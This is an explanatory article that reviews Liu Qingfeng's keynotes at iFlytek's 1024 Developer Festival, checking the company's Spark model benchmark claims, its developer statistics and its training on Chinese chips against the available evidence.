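# Liu Qingfeng's keynotes at iFlytek's 1024 Global Developer Festival

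## The festival, the speaker and the first Spark models

Liu Qingfeng (刘庆峰) is the founder and chairman of iFlytek (科大讯飞), a Chinese company that began with speech technology and now sells AI products to schools, hospitals, businesses and consumers. iFlytek holds its 1024 Global Developer Festival each autumn, and Liu gives the keynote. Since 2023 he has used it to launch new versions of Spark (讯飞星火), the company's family of large language models, programs that write text and answer questions in ordinary language. He has also compared Spark with American models, argued for computing power built on Chinese chips and talked about AI safety. He returns to these subjects every year, so readers can check many of his claims against later events.

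### The festival and its places

The festival's name comes from computing, where 1,024 is a round number in binary, two to the tenth power. It can also be read as a date, 24 October (10/24). China Daily's *Hefei embraces first world voice expo* (2018) gives this explanation and another, that 1,024 is the "most basic gene sequence" of artificial intelligence.

The first festival took place on 24 October 2017 in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province in eastern China and iFlytek's home city. A photograph in China Daily's *iFLYTEK to hold festival for worldwide developers* (2019) shows guests there trying out a voice robot. In 2018 the festival merged with the World Voice Expo, a trade fair for speech and AI products, according to China Daily's *5th World Voice Expo opens in Hefei* (2022).

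Local government has been heavily involved since the expo began. Anhui's vice-governor spoke at the 2018 opening and promoted "China Speech Valley", an industrial park in Hefei. In 2023 the national Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Anhui government were patrons, a provincial department and the city of Hefei were the official hosts, and iFlytek organised the event. Gelonghui's *科大訊飛(002230.SZ):公司承辦的第六屆世界聲博會暨2023科大訊飛全球1024開發者節將於10月24日至29日在合肥市奧體中心舉行* (2023) reports these roles from the company's notice to investors.

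In October 2026 the technology site IT Home wrote in *科大讯飞1024开发者节猛攒大招* (2026) that the festival had gone through ten years. This is correct as a count of editions, since the yearly festival began in 2017 and so reached its tenth edition, but only its ninth anniversary, in 2026. The numbering of the connected events is consistent with this. The expo and the developer competition both began in 2018. The expo reached its sixth edition in 2023, and Liu called the 2026 competition the ninth, as quoted in iFlytek's *全球超5.2万支团队参赛！科大讯飞AI开发者大赛迎来巅峰决赛* (2026). Only the 2022 dates are unclear. China Daily first reported an opening on 24 October and then, in *World Voice Expo kicks off in Hefei* (2022), a start on 18 November. Some activities may have kept the symbolic October date, with the exhibition following later.

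Liu gave the 2026 keynote in Beijing on 22 October. Zhao (2026) reported in *科大讯飞1024开发者节北京科博展启幕在即* that the Beijing exhibition was at the second phase of the China National Convention Center and that Hefei had a parallel one. The competition final stayed in Hefei, and Liu also spoke at its opening on 24 October.

### The speaker and his audience

iFlytek's shares trade on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Liu is the company's legal representative and vouches by name for the accuracy of its accounts. In iFlytek's *2023 年年度报告* (2024), its annual report for 2023, the company describes its history as a move from machines that can listen and speak to machines that can understand and think. Speech recognition, speech synthesis and machine translation came first, and the language models arrived after more than two decades of that work.

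A festival keynote is therefore also a listed company's product launch. The day before the 2023 festival, investors could read that Liu would present Spark V3.0 as better than ChatGPT in Chinese and equal to it in English. A year later, iFlytek (2024) invited shareholders in its investor slides to follow the coming festival. The figures in the speeches come from a company with an interest in how they sound, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

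Outside programmers use iFlytek's AI tools through the iFlytek Open Platform. In its English release on the 2023 keynote, iFlytek (2023) reported that the platform had grown by 1.434 million developer teams since the launch of Spark in May, "an over 331% year-on-year increase". The release gives a total of 5.528 million teams, so the platform had grown by about 35 per cent in those months. The 331 per cent seems to compare the number of new teams with the number that joined in the same period of the year before, which is legitimate but easy to misread.

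Liu's words reach the public through company releases, press reports and interviews around the event. It is unclear whether a full transcript or video of any festival keynote is publicly available. The releases quote him in fragments, and reporters often repeat the company's own material. For example, the line that only a thriving ecosystem gives AI a great future appears in iFlytek's 2023 release, in its 2026 article on the competition and in ITHome's report on the Beijing keynote. Interviews can be more revealing because he has to answer questions.

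The record of Liu's own claims before 2023 is too thin to judge him as a forecaster in those years. When iFlytek announced a fund of 1.02 billion yuan for developers in October 2017, Hu Yu, the executive president, rather than Liu, explained it in China Daily's *iFlytek plans incubators for startups* (2017). Coverage of later festivals focused on exhibits, forums and visiting speakers, or on the size of the developer platform, which Xinhua Silk Road put at 2.65 million developers at the time of one festival. The company's ambitions in that period are better documented than the speeches. In 2022 it started a programme named Super Brain 2030, which aimed to build machines that perceive better than people, understand specialist knowledge and keep improving themselves, and to bring companion robots into family homes.

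### How a language model works

A large language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are often parts of words. Given a passage, it calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The calculation uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers are called parameters. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*, identify a huge number of parameters as the defining feature of large language models. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI built in 2020, had about 175 billion.

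Training sets the model's parameters. The network predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. Inference is using the finished model to answer requests. Companies usually charge for it by the number of tokens the model reads and writes.

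Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications at the same time. Training is more demanding. A large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks and constantly exchange results, so each chip's memory and the speed of the links between chips matter as much as raw calculating power. Running one copy of the model for inference takes far fewer chips. Most developers have preferred chips from the American company Nvidia for training. For iFlytek, the main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series.

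A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing models. Jiang, Li and Miao (2024), in *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测*, say its purpose is to measure performance on particular tasks in a standardised way. To rank 14 models in Chinese, they combined human judges' ratings with the share of correct answers in academic subjects, giving each part a weight. Other tasks or weights could produce a different order, so a statement that one model "beats" another means little unless the reader knows which test was used and who ran it.

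### Blacklisting and export controls

On 9 October 2019, about two weeks before that year's festival, the United States put iFlytek on its Entity List, a register of organisations that may not receive American-controlled goods without a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added 28 Chinese entities at once in *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019): 20 public security bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. It said it listed them because they had been implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uighurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The bureau said the companies had enabled this, but did not describe separately what each had done.

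The listing covered all items subject to US export rules. The bureau would refuse licences by default, except in a few categories.

The second US action to hurt iFlytek came on 7 October 2022, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) extended controls to advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It also widened the range of foreign-made products that certain Chinese entities already on the list could not obtain without a licence. iFlytek counts itself as "twice" listed, and its president dated the renewed pressure to that day. According to Finet, he told investors that the company had to rearrange its supply chain and some of its contracts, which slowed new orders.

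These restrictions were a serious handicap for a seller of speech software. After ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, they threatened the company's survival, because a company that cannot buy or use enough chips cannot train its next model and would end up depending on somebody else's. iFlytek responded by working with Huawei on domestic compute (国产算力), AI computing power built on Chinese-designed chips. In the annual report, iFlytek describes a joint team of several hundred people who rewrote basic software routines to get more out of the hardware.

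iFlytek has also turned this predicament into a sales argument. In *关于讯飞星火大模型升级发布会的提示性公告* (2024), a stock-exchange notice for a Spark launch in Beijing, the company presented its independence from foreign suppliers as a "unique advantage" won under extreme American pressure, and listed customers such as the state-owned China Mobile and CHN Energy. When Liu speaks about Chinese chips, he is describing a constraint on his company and also advertising to buyers who care about that independence.

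### The launch of May 2023

iFlytek began its language model project in December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liu presented the result in Hefei on 6 May 2023, under the English name SparkDesk. He demonstrated it live: in the account of Global Times' *China's iFlytek launches AI-generative language model SparkDesk to rival ChatGPT* (2023), he asked it by voice, in Chinese and English, to assess student essays and to invent a story in which Confucius attends the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Members of the audience could put questions as well.

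On stage, Liu claimed that Spark already did better than ChatGPT in Chinese at generating text, answering knowledge questions and solving mathematics problems. "We aim to exceed ChatGPT's capabilities in Chinese language by October 24," he said, promising "a similar level" in English (Zhao, 2023, *China's iFLYTEK unveils AI model, vows to excel ChatGPT by October*). October 24 was the opening day of that year's festival.

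Three days later the company gave investors the intermediate targets, which Gelonghui published in *科大訊飛(002230.SZ)星火大模型後續里程碑目標* (2023). By 9 June Spark was to look up information to answer questions about current events, and to improve in long conversations and mathematics. By 15 August it was to write better code and make its handling of images and other media available to customers. The target for 24 October was to benchmark against ChatGPT and surpass it in Chinese (對標ChatGPT, 在中文上超越), with English at a "comparable" level (相當的水平). The verb 對標 means to take something as one's benchmark, and is looser than "equal". iFlytek said it would establish the result through scientific and systematic evaluation, but did not name a test or an outside evaluator.

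Liu's October promise was to catch up with GPT-3.5, the older ChatGPT model. TechNode's *iFlytek unveils large language model claims it outperforms ChatGPT* (2023) reported the target as the chatbot's "current level", and China Daily's *iFlytek chairman* (2023) reported Liu repeating it in similar terms at a congress in Tianjin on 18 May. OpenAI had by then released its stronger model, GPT-4, which Liu treated as a separate goal for the first half of 2024. Pandaily's *iFLYTEK’s Liu Qingfeng* (2023) reported those remarks, in which he also conceded that "we still have gaps" with ChatGPT. iFlytek later compared Spark V3.0 with GPT-3.5 as well. The promise was less daring than the headlines suggested, though still demanding for a model five months into development.

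Liu was more guarded off stage. In an interview reported in Jiang's *iFlytek launches large language model SparkDesk*, he said Spark was ahead of ChatGPT in long Chinese texts but admitted it was behind in English. At the launch, he had also acknowledged that models like Spark are slow to take in new knowledge, mix up facts and make up historical episodes. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Global Times that ChatGPT still led in computing strength and stability, though Chinese firms might excel in certain areas.

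Some users doubted that Spark was iFlytek's own work, because it sometimes mentioned ChatGPT or OpenAI when asked what it was. The company denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT. In *科大讯飞股份有限公司投资者关系活动记录表* (2023), the record of a meeting with fund managers on 11 May, iFlytek attributed these answers to the many mentions of OpenAI in Spark's training data and argued that a repackaged ChatGPT could not respond faster or score better than the original. The first explanation is plausible, since models often give wrong answers about their own origin. But it leaves open whether the training data included answers written by ChatGPT, which would produce the same behavior even if Spark were iFlytek's own model.

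The hardware used to develop the first Spark is also unclear. TechNode, citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, reported in May that iFlytek had developed it on Huawei's Ascend chips. At a business forum that August, Liu said that large language models had until then basically been trained on Nvidia's chips, and that other chips could handle only minor tuning and training. According to Li (2023), in *iFlytek founder Liu Qingfeng*, he added that Huawei had now matched Nvidia's A100 and that the problem was basically solved. iFlytek dates its first public model trained entirely on a Chinese platform to January 2024. The company may have used Ascend chips for some of the work on the May version, but its own chronology does not support the idea that the model was trained entirely on them.

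At the launch, Liu also forecast that net profit would grow by more than 30 per cent a year from 2023. iFlytek reported growth of 17 per cent for that year in its annual report. Excluding one-off items such as certain government subsidies, profit fell by 72 per cent.

iFlytek released V1.5 on 9 June and V2.0 on 15 August, both on the announced days. *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin* (Li, 2023) reports that the company opened Spark to the general public in early September, soon after the government had approved a first group of AI models for release. By Liu's October keynote, people outside the company had had seven weeks to try the model.

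## 2023 and 2024: comparisons with ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 24 October 2023, the date he had promised in May, Liu presented Spark V3.0 at the festival in Hefei. He said it was better than GPT-3.5, the older ChatGPT model, in Chinese and equal to it in English. Another deadline, for matching GPT-4, fell between this keynote and the next. At the next festival, on 24 October 2024, he launched Spark 4.0 Turbo, which the company compared with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

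### Spark V3.0 and GPT-3.5

A test score supported the claim about English. Between 16 and 20 October, Spark V3.0 scored 85.1 per cent on 48 tasks from OpenAI's published test set, against 84.3 per cent for GPT-3.5, according to *iFlytek Announces Collaboration with Huawei*. iFlytek presumably ran this test itself. A lead of 0.8 points is fair grounds for saying "equal". Liu admitted on stage that Spark was slightly weaker at open-ended English questions.

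For Chinese, Liu cited a second test from the same five days, in which Spark outperformed GPT-3.5 in text generation, language understanding, knowledge questions, logical reasoning, mathematics and coding. iFlytek normally counts a seventh ability, handling images and other media, but GPT-3.5 worked only with text. The test appears to be the one iFlytek described to investors the following April, which had 481 types of task designed under the leadership of the State Key Laboratory of Cognitive Intelligence. iFlytek runs that laboratory jointly with a university, so the company was involved in designing the test.

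Liu also told the audience that a report by the Guoyan Institute of Economic Research had found V3.0 stronger overall than ChatGPT. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) describes the institute as affiliated with a research centre of China's cabinet, and reports the finding without scores.

iFlytek therefore met its May timetable on the promised day, by its own measure and that of a state-affiliated institute. A more independent check came in January 2024 with the Chinese-language ranking by Jiang, Li and Miao of the University of Hong Kong, which combined human ratings with exam questions.

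| Score out of 100, in Chinese | Spark V3.0 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language (weight 40.56%) | 72.61 | 72.96 | 80.60 | 82.59 |
| School and university subjects (32.22%) | 66.67 | 33.17 | 65.79 | 67.82 |
| Safety and responsibility (27.22%) | 66.61 | 62.72 | 59.00 | 67.25 |
| Overall | 69.06 | 57.35 | 69.95 | 73.66 |

Spark beat GPT-3.5 by almost 12 points overall, which supports Liu's claim, but nearly all of the lead came from the subject questions. GPT-3.5 answered only 26 per cent of the secondary-school questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Oddly, it did better on the university questions. If the subject questions are excluded and the other two categories keep their relative weights, the lead shrinks to just over one point. The two models were level in general language.

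Liu also called V3.0 the most capable of the mainstream Chinese models, Feng reported in *iFlytek experiences significant stock loss despite good news*. In the same ranking, however, Jiang, Li and Miao placed it fifth, behind Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 2 as well as the two GPT-4 models. Baidu had launched Ernie Bot 4 only a week before the keynote.

Liu made his boldest comparison of 2023 in medicine, saying that a medical version of Spark had overtaken GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at answering medical questions, understanding medical language, writing professional documents and recommending diagnoses and treatments. He cited data from 120,000 cases of actual use and a third-party test. The tester was probably a state centre for science and technology information, which compared the models on six kinds of medical task. When iFlytek's health subsidiary later applied to list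 in Hong Kong, it claimed in its prospectus only that the model beat "GPT", without giving a version number. Longport's *$90 billion AI giant "A splits H" IPO launched* pointed out that the prospectus gave no further details. The claim may be right, but outsiders had little information to check it.

He was more careful about general ability. Cao's *iFlytek says its large language model outperforms ChatGPT in Chinese* reported that Liu admitted a "real gap" between Chinese models and GPT-4. He listed complex reasoning, learning from a few examples, handling very long texts, and working with text, images and sound together. According to NetEase's *IFlytek Spark V3.0 Release* (2023), he added that only a scientific spirit of "seeking truth from facts" would allow China to overtake.

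### The share fall of 24 October 2023

That afternoon iFlytek's shares fell by the Shenzhen exchange's daily limit. They closed at 46.7 yuan, down 9.97 per cent, according to Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0”*. The company lost about 12 billion yuan in market value, according to Tongzhou Old Cat's *IFLYTEK suffered from "censorship" and lost 12 billion yuan in one day* (2023). This is consistent with a fall of 5.17 yuan on some 2.31 billion shares, which comes to 11.9 billion yuan.

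Parents had complained about an article on one of iFlytek's learning devices, tablets that help children with schoolwork. The article was titled "Lin Xiangru", after an ancient statesman famous for his forbearance. Photographs on social media showed a complaint that the device had called Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. Reuters reported this account in *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao* but could not verify it.

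iFlytek said it had permanently removed the text, which had come from a third party, and had begun a systematic investigation. Liu gave his own explanation to the Chinese press. A supplier had put the article on the device for trial while the review was still under way, he said, and iFlytek had punished both the supplier and members of its own staff. As a remedy, the company extended to the learning devices the content review it already used for its large model. Feng found many parents still dissatisfied and asking for more effective measures.

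Social media users accused the device of generating the essay, and Reuters treated the episode as an example of how unpredictable generative AI can be. If Liu's explanation is correct, Spark did not write the essay; iFlytek failed to check a supplier's material properly and used the language model's filters as part of the fix.

Investors had other reasons to sell. Shi (2023), in *IFlytek's Shares Drop After AI Firm's Third-Quarter Profit Sinks*, reported that the shares fell 5.1 per cent to 51.08 yuan on Friday 20 October, after iFlytek announced an 82 per cent fall in quarterly profit. But Tuesday's closing price and percentage fall imply that the shares stood at about 51.87 yuan on Monday, slightly above Friday's close. The poor results help to explain why investors were nervous, but not why the shares fell on Tuesday. Pandaily also considered the complaint the most probable cause.

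The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, and companies use it for several problems. The problem here was content control, or whether a text is acceptable under Chinese political rules. The Communist Party officially venerates Mao, and the state censors criticism of its past and present leaders. The limits are not simple for a reviewer to apply, since the Party itself condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave error in 1981. The article's offence was therefore probably what it said about Mao's character.

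Other kinds of safety test would not have caught it. Jiang, Li and Miao asked models directly about subjects such as crime, bodily harm, privacy and discrimination, and also tried to trick them into harmful answers, but none of the categories covered political history. Spark V3.0 resisted the tricks better than the other 13 models. The episode was also unrelated to AI systems escaping human control, a subject Liu took up in later years. One article had wiped out market value equal to about 120 times the company's profit for the first nine months of the year.

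### Feixing-1 and the GPT-4 deadline

Liu planned to meet his GPT-4 target in the first half of 2024 with a model called Spark V4.0. At the 2023 festival, iFlytek and Huawei launched Feixing-1 (飞星一号), a computing platform built on Huawei's Ascend chips, to train the model. Xu Zhijun, then Huawei's rotating chairman, took part in the launch. Liu recalled at the launch that when the United States blacklisted iFlytek, his first thought had been to ask Huawei how to cope.

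In company records from 2024, iFlytek describes Feixing-1 as a cluster of ten thousand cards (circuit boards that carry AI chips). Gong (2024) reported in *iFlytek's upgraded AI model 'better than GPT-4 Turbo' in 3 areas* that the first model trained on it, Spark V3.5, came out on 30 January 2024 after more than 90 days of training. The platform had launched 98 days earlier, so training must have begun before the launch or almost immediately after it.

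iFlytek now compared itself with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023. It claimed that V3.5 was better at language understanding, mathematics and voice interaction, and reached 91 per cent of its rival's level with images and other media. TechNode's *iFlytek claims the latest version of its AI model is as powerful* (2024) noted that the company did not specify its criteria.

At a meeting Liu attended in April 2024, investors asked about the deadline. The company answered that it would match GPT-4's best current level in June and would show this on neutral international test sets, on the 481-task system, and in abilities that a developer cannot improve by drilling a model on test questions, "such as code and mathematics". It also complained that companies paid for places on many Chinese rankings. This standard was clearer than the one in the stage announcement, and it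 allowed for GPT-4's own progress.

In an outside test that month, SuperCLUE, a Chinese evaluation team, put 2,194 questions in Chinese to 32 models and used four AI models to mark the answers. GPT-4 Turbo finished more than four points ahead of the best Chinese models, from Baidu and Baichuan, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the four markers, which may have helped its score, though human reviewers agreed with the marks in about 94 per cent of the cases they checked. SuperCLUE's list of leading Chinese developers over the previous year did not include iFlytek.

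Liu launched V4.0 in Beijing on 27 June, three days before the deadline. iFlytek said it beat GPT-4 Turbo in five of the seven abilities and came first on eight international test sets. In *iFlytek chairman touts latest AI Spark 4.0 model as comparable to GPT-4*, Dong (2024) reported that it trailed in coding and in handling images and other media, but judged that the company had kept its promise. By the standard iFlytek had given investors in April, it had kept the promise only in part, because V4.0 still trailed in coding, one of the two abilities the company had singled out.

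OpenAI had also released a newer model, GPT-4o, in May. At the June launch, Liu predicted that the gap would "widen again", perhaps to more than a year, once GPT-5 arrived with more parameters, more data and a longer training run.

### Spark 4.0 Turbo and the first reasoning models

At the festival on 24 October 2024, iFlytek claimed that Spark 4.0 Turbo had passed GPT-4 Turbo in all seven abilities, including the two in which V4.0 had been behind. China Daily (2025) attributes this to "back-to-back tests based on real data" and singles out code generation, but gives no scores and does not name a tester. The company claimed a lead over the newer GPT-4o only in mathematics and coding, according to TechNode's *iFLYTEK launches Spark Multilingual Model and Spark 4.0 Turbo* (2024). The public had less evidence for judging the claims than in 2023, when iFlytek had at least given a score for English.

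The choice of rival matters in all these comparisons, because OpenAI's models were ageing while iFlytek caught up with them.

| Spark release | What iFlytek claimed | Rival's release | Rival's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.0, 24 October 2023 | Ahead of GPT-3.5 in Chinese, equal in English | November 2022 | 11 months |
| V3.5, 30 January 2024 | Ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in three areas | November 2023 | 3 months |
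| V4.0, 27 June 2024 | Ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in five of seven abilities | November 2023 | 8 months |
| 4.0 Turbo, 24 October 2024 | Ahead of GPT-4 Turbo in all seven abilities | November 2023 | 11 months |
| 4.0 Turbo, 24 October 2024 | Ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and coding | May 2024 | 5 months |

At both festivals, iFlytek claimed to have surpassed an OpenAI model in every area, but that model was about eleven months old and OpenAI already had a better one. iFlytek's claims against newer models were narrower. This is consistent with what the company told investors in April 2024, that Chinese models were half a year to a year behind American ones.

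By the 2024 festival, the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo also omitted the main development of that autumn, OpenAI's release of a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it slower but much better at mathematics and other problems with several stages. iFlytek was adopting similar methods. A broker's note in Futu's *Big models enable commercialization to accelerate the expansion of domestic computing power* lists very long chains of thought, tree search (trying several lines of solution and pursuing the promising ones) and having the model check its own work. According to the note, the company expected to reach o1's level in mathematics by the end of 2024, but the note does not attribute this forecast to Liu personally.

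ChinAI's *Chinese open source models lead foreign ones* reported that the gap between the best foreign and the best Chinese model on SuperCLUE's Chinese-language tests shrank from 30 per cent in May 2023 to 1.29 per cent in August 2024, before o1 widened it to 8 per cent. On the hardest tasks, o1-preview scored 64.89 and the best Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus, scored 51.09. Liu had predicted in June that the gap would open again, and it did so in less than three months, before OpenAI released GPT-5.

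None of these tests covers Spark 4.0 Turbo itself. The nearest comparison is a later one from the University of Hong Kong, *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, in which the related Spark 4.0 Ultra scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 84. It tested reasoning across text and images, where iFlytek had not claimed to beat GPT-4o. The scores suggest this was still one of Spark's weaker areas.

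### Feixing-2

iFlytek also announced a second platform, Feixing-2 (飞星二号), at the 2024 festival, to extend the computing power it had built with Huawei and to help develop later versions of Spark. Futu's note describes the step as one from "10,000 cards to 10,000 P". The two figures measure different things. The first is a number of cards, and P stands for petaflops, a speed of a thousand trillion calculations a second.

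Huawei's Ascend 910B, the chip of that generation, delivers about 0.3 to 0.4 P at the precision common in training. On that basis, Feixing-1 had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 P, and 10,000 P would take around 25,000 to 33,000 cards of the same type. The announcement would then mean a roughly threefold increase, but the company may have had a different chip or precision in mind. It is also unclear whether the launch meant that the machines were running or that work on them had begun.

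Five days before the festival, executives had told investors that they expected the central and local governments to help pay for iFlytek's computing power because the company was a member of China's "national team" in AI. They said they did not plan a large increase in the company's own spending on it. Liu did not represent the company at that meeting.

### What the developer figures count

In his 2023 keynote, Liu presented Spark as the centre of a growing ecosystem. But the 1.434 million developer teams added since May had joined the iFlytek Open Platform as a whole, which then offered 603 AI capabilities and solutions, including speech tools that iFlytek had sold for years. The figure therefore included teams that signed up for speech recognition as well as those building on Spark.

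NetEase reported from the same event that 178,000 of the new developers, about one in eight, were working with large models. iFlytek said roughly 15,000 developers had used Spark Assistant, a tool for building applications on the model, to make about 29,000 applications since June. The company also counted 12 million Spark users in the seven weeks since the model had opened to the public, including anyone who tried it once.

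In April 2024 iFlytek told investors that its developers were teams whose real names it had verified. This excludes anonymous sign-ups, but it does not show how many teams were active or paying. The company lets developers use its tools free at first and charges them once their products succeed.

The best figures for 2024 date from before the festival. At an expo in Tianjin that June, Liu said that more than 2 million teams had joined in the past year, according to iFlytek's *Embracing the Future of Autonomous and Controllable Large Models* (2024). A week later, at the V4.0 launch, the total was 7.02 million, up from 5.528 million in October 2023. Dong described these as developers who had used Spark V3.5, but the number fits the growth of the whole platform so well that it is almost certainly the count of everyone registered there. Just over 400,000 were developers outside China, compared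 with somewhat more than 100,000 in 2023.

By the autumn of 2024, iFlytek was also citing its contracts, a narrower but more solid measure. Before the festival, it told investors that it led the industry in both the number and the value of publicly announced large-model contracts from January to September, citing an outside count of tenders. Its customers included the oil companies PetroChina and CNOOC. In both projects, state telecom operators managed delivery and supplied the computing power, and Spark was one of several models in use.

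## 2025 and 2026: training models on Chinese chips

iFlytek launched Spark X1.5 at the 2025 festival, on 6 November, and Liu presented Spark X2.6 in Beijing on 22 October 2026. In both years the company's main selling point was that it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips.

### Spark X1.5 and the reasoning problem

iFlytek's first reasoning model, Spark X1, came out on 15 January 2025. The company said it had trained X1 wholly on Huawei chips, China Daily reported. Reasoning models need an extra stage of training. The model writes many long solutions to a problem, a program checks which of them reached the right answer, and the training software makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. The machines have to alternate between inference and training all the time, and they have to produce enormous amounts of text quickly.

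ijiwei reported that iFlytek and Huawei ran into trouble at exactly these points. They also had to tune the operators, the basic software routines that carry out each calculation on a chip. Developers who use Nvidia's chips get most of these ready-made.

X1.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 293 billion parameters, of which it uses 30 billion to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router (itself a small network) scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their results. X1.5 therefore does about a tenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, which would use every parameter for every token.

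The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since any expert may be needed for the next token and all of them must stay in memory. At one byte per parameter, 293 billion parameters take up 293 gigabytes, which fits within the 512 gigabytes of a server with eight Ascend 910B chips. At two bytes per parameter, they would not fit. The one-byte figure is consistent with the claim in Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils "Spark X1.5" Deep Reasoning Model* (2025) that X1.5 can run on a single Ascend server.

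Press reports gave conflicting versions of the performance claims for X1.5. KrASIA's *iFlytek unveils Spark X1.5 model* put the model's overall capability at 95 per cent of GPT-5's level and reported that it achieved 93 per cent of "international benchmark performance". According to Taibo's *IFlytek releases Spark X1.5 deep reasoning model* (2025), the 95 per cent referred to Spark's abilities across more than 130 languages, and the 93 per cent to its training efficiency compared with foreign competitors. Taibo's narrower version of both claims is probably closer to what iFlytek meant. Ma (2025), in *iFlytek holds international LLM symposium*, had already reported support for over 130 languages in July.

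Pandaily also reported that X1.5 ranked first on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. Several leading models were close to full marks by then, so first place meant little. A reported rise in "reasoning efficiency" from 25 to 84 per cent came without an explanation of what the percentages measured.

The theme of the launch was "AI that understands you better". According to Pandaily, which does not quote Liu on this point, the company argued that as models become more alike in raw ability, the advantage will lie with those that respond to people's needs and feelings and stay quiet when appropriate. In practice, this meant recognising tone of voice and facial expressions, following several speakers in a noisy room from up to five metres away, and remembering a user's preferences. The argument suits a company that built its business on speech technology. It also shifts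 competition to an area with no agreed benchmark, and iFlytek gave no scores for it.

### Why long tasks are hard on Chinese chips

In August 2026 iFlytek's president, Wu Xiaoru, promised investors that the model for that year's festival would reach China's first tier in coding and in value for money. He also promised an interim version by the end of the month, according to Securities Times' *科大讯飞将于今年全球1024开发者节推出全新主力通用大模型* (2026). The interim version, X2.5, came a week late, on 7 September. 每日经济新闻's *讯飞星火X2.5正式发布，基于全国产算力完成全流程训练及推理* (2026) gives its size as 293 billion parameters, with 30 billion active. X2.6 is the same size, so the cloud model has not grown since X1.5. Liu said in an interview after the 2026 keynote that iFlytek was deliberately not making it very large.

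The context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, grew from 256,000 tokens in X2.5, according to LLM Reference's *Spark X2.5 293B*, to a million in X2.6. Programming and agent tasks need this room because everything an agent reads and does stays in its context. An agent repairing software, for example, reads files, runs a test, reads the error message and tries again.

For every token in the context, the model calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses to write later tokens. The software stores them in a KV cache to avoid calculating them again. In a typical model with 60 layers, the cache might take a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a million tokens would fill about 250 gigabytes, almost four times the memory of one Ascend 910B. (The 60 layers are an illustration, not iFlytek's published design.) Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can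 read its memory, is the other limit. The chip has to read the stored keys and values and the active parameters for each new token, and if the memory is slow, the calculating units sit idle.

Training is even harder because the chips must also store intermediate results for the whole text until they have adjusted the parameters. Liu told reporters that long coding and agent tasks had previously not fit on Chinese chips, and that training on them had been too inefficient.

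### Training four times faster

iFlytek's remedy for training is to divide the work according to the length of each task. A very long text has to be split among many chips, which then spend time exchanging results. A short one fits on a few chips, and splitting it further would be wasteful. A fixed arrangement serves one of the two badly. iFlytek's software assigns computing resources by length instead, and the company says this makes training on very long contexts about four times as efficient.

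Liu illustrated the gain on stage by saying that a major new version used to take iFlytek a year, while others took three months, according to 华龙网's *从科大讯飞“1024”开发者节 看全国产AI的技术跃迁和落地实践* (2026). A fourfold speedup would cut iFlytek's time to three months as well.

ITHome gave a different starting point, a roughly fivefold gap to Nvidia's H200 in training on very long contexts and complex code. On that basis, a job that takes three months on H200 chips would have taken iFlytek 15 months at first and would now take three and three-quarter months, a quarter longer than on the H200. Nvidia has since released a better generation of chips, Blackwell.

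Both sums are too favourable to iFlytek, because the fourfold gain applies only to training on very long contexts. If that work made up half of the year, the new total would be seven and a half months. Liu's example is also hard to reconcile with the efficiency claim of 2025, since a company that trains at 93 per cent of its foreign competitors' efficiency should not need four times as long. The 93 per cent figure may have covered only texts of ordinary length, or measured how much of each chip's capacity the software used.

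*科大讯飞发布端云一体星火X2.6，端侧4B小模型本地处理敏感信息* (吕, 2026) reports that the company put X2.6's training time at two to three months. But X2.6 appeared only about 45 days after X2.5. It has the same number of parameters, so it was probably a further round of training on an existing model, and its training time is a poor guide to how long a major version would take from scratch. *要“用得起”也要“用得好”，科大讯飞为行业重算AI“成本账* (界面, 2026) quotes Liu as saying two or three training *runs*, which would fit this reading.

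It is also unclear which chip iFlytek used. In April the company told investors that it planned to release a flagship model on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 platform in October, but 吕 found that iFlytek did not disclose the chip at the launch.

### The KV cache and the price of a token

For inference, iFlytek combined a four-layer KV cache with software that spreads the work over different kinds of Chinese chips. The layers presumably range from the chip's own fast memory to larger, slower disks. When an agent sends its long history back to the model for the next step, the system can fetch the stored keys and values from one of the layers. Liu said the hit rate, the share of this material found in the cache, had risen from 63 to 95.7 per cent. The company says inference as a whole became 4.5 times more efficient.

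X2.6 costs customers 0.9 yuan per million input tokens, or 0.08 yuan per million for tokens already in the cache.

| Hit rate | Cached tokens | New tokens | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
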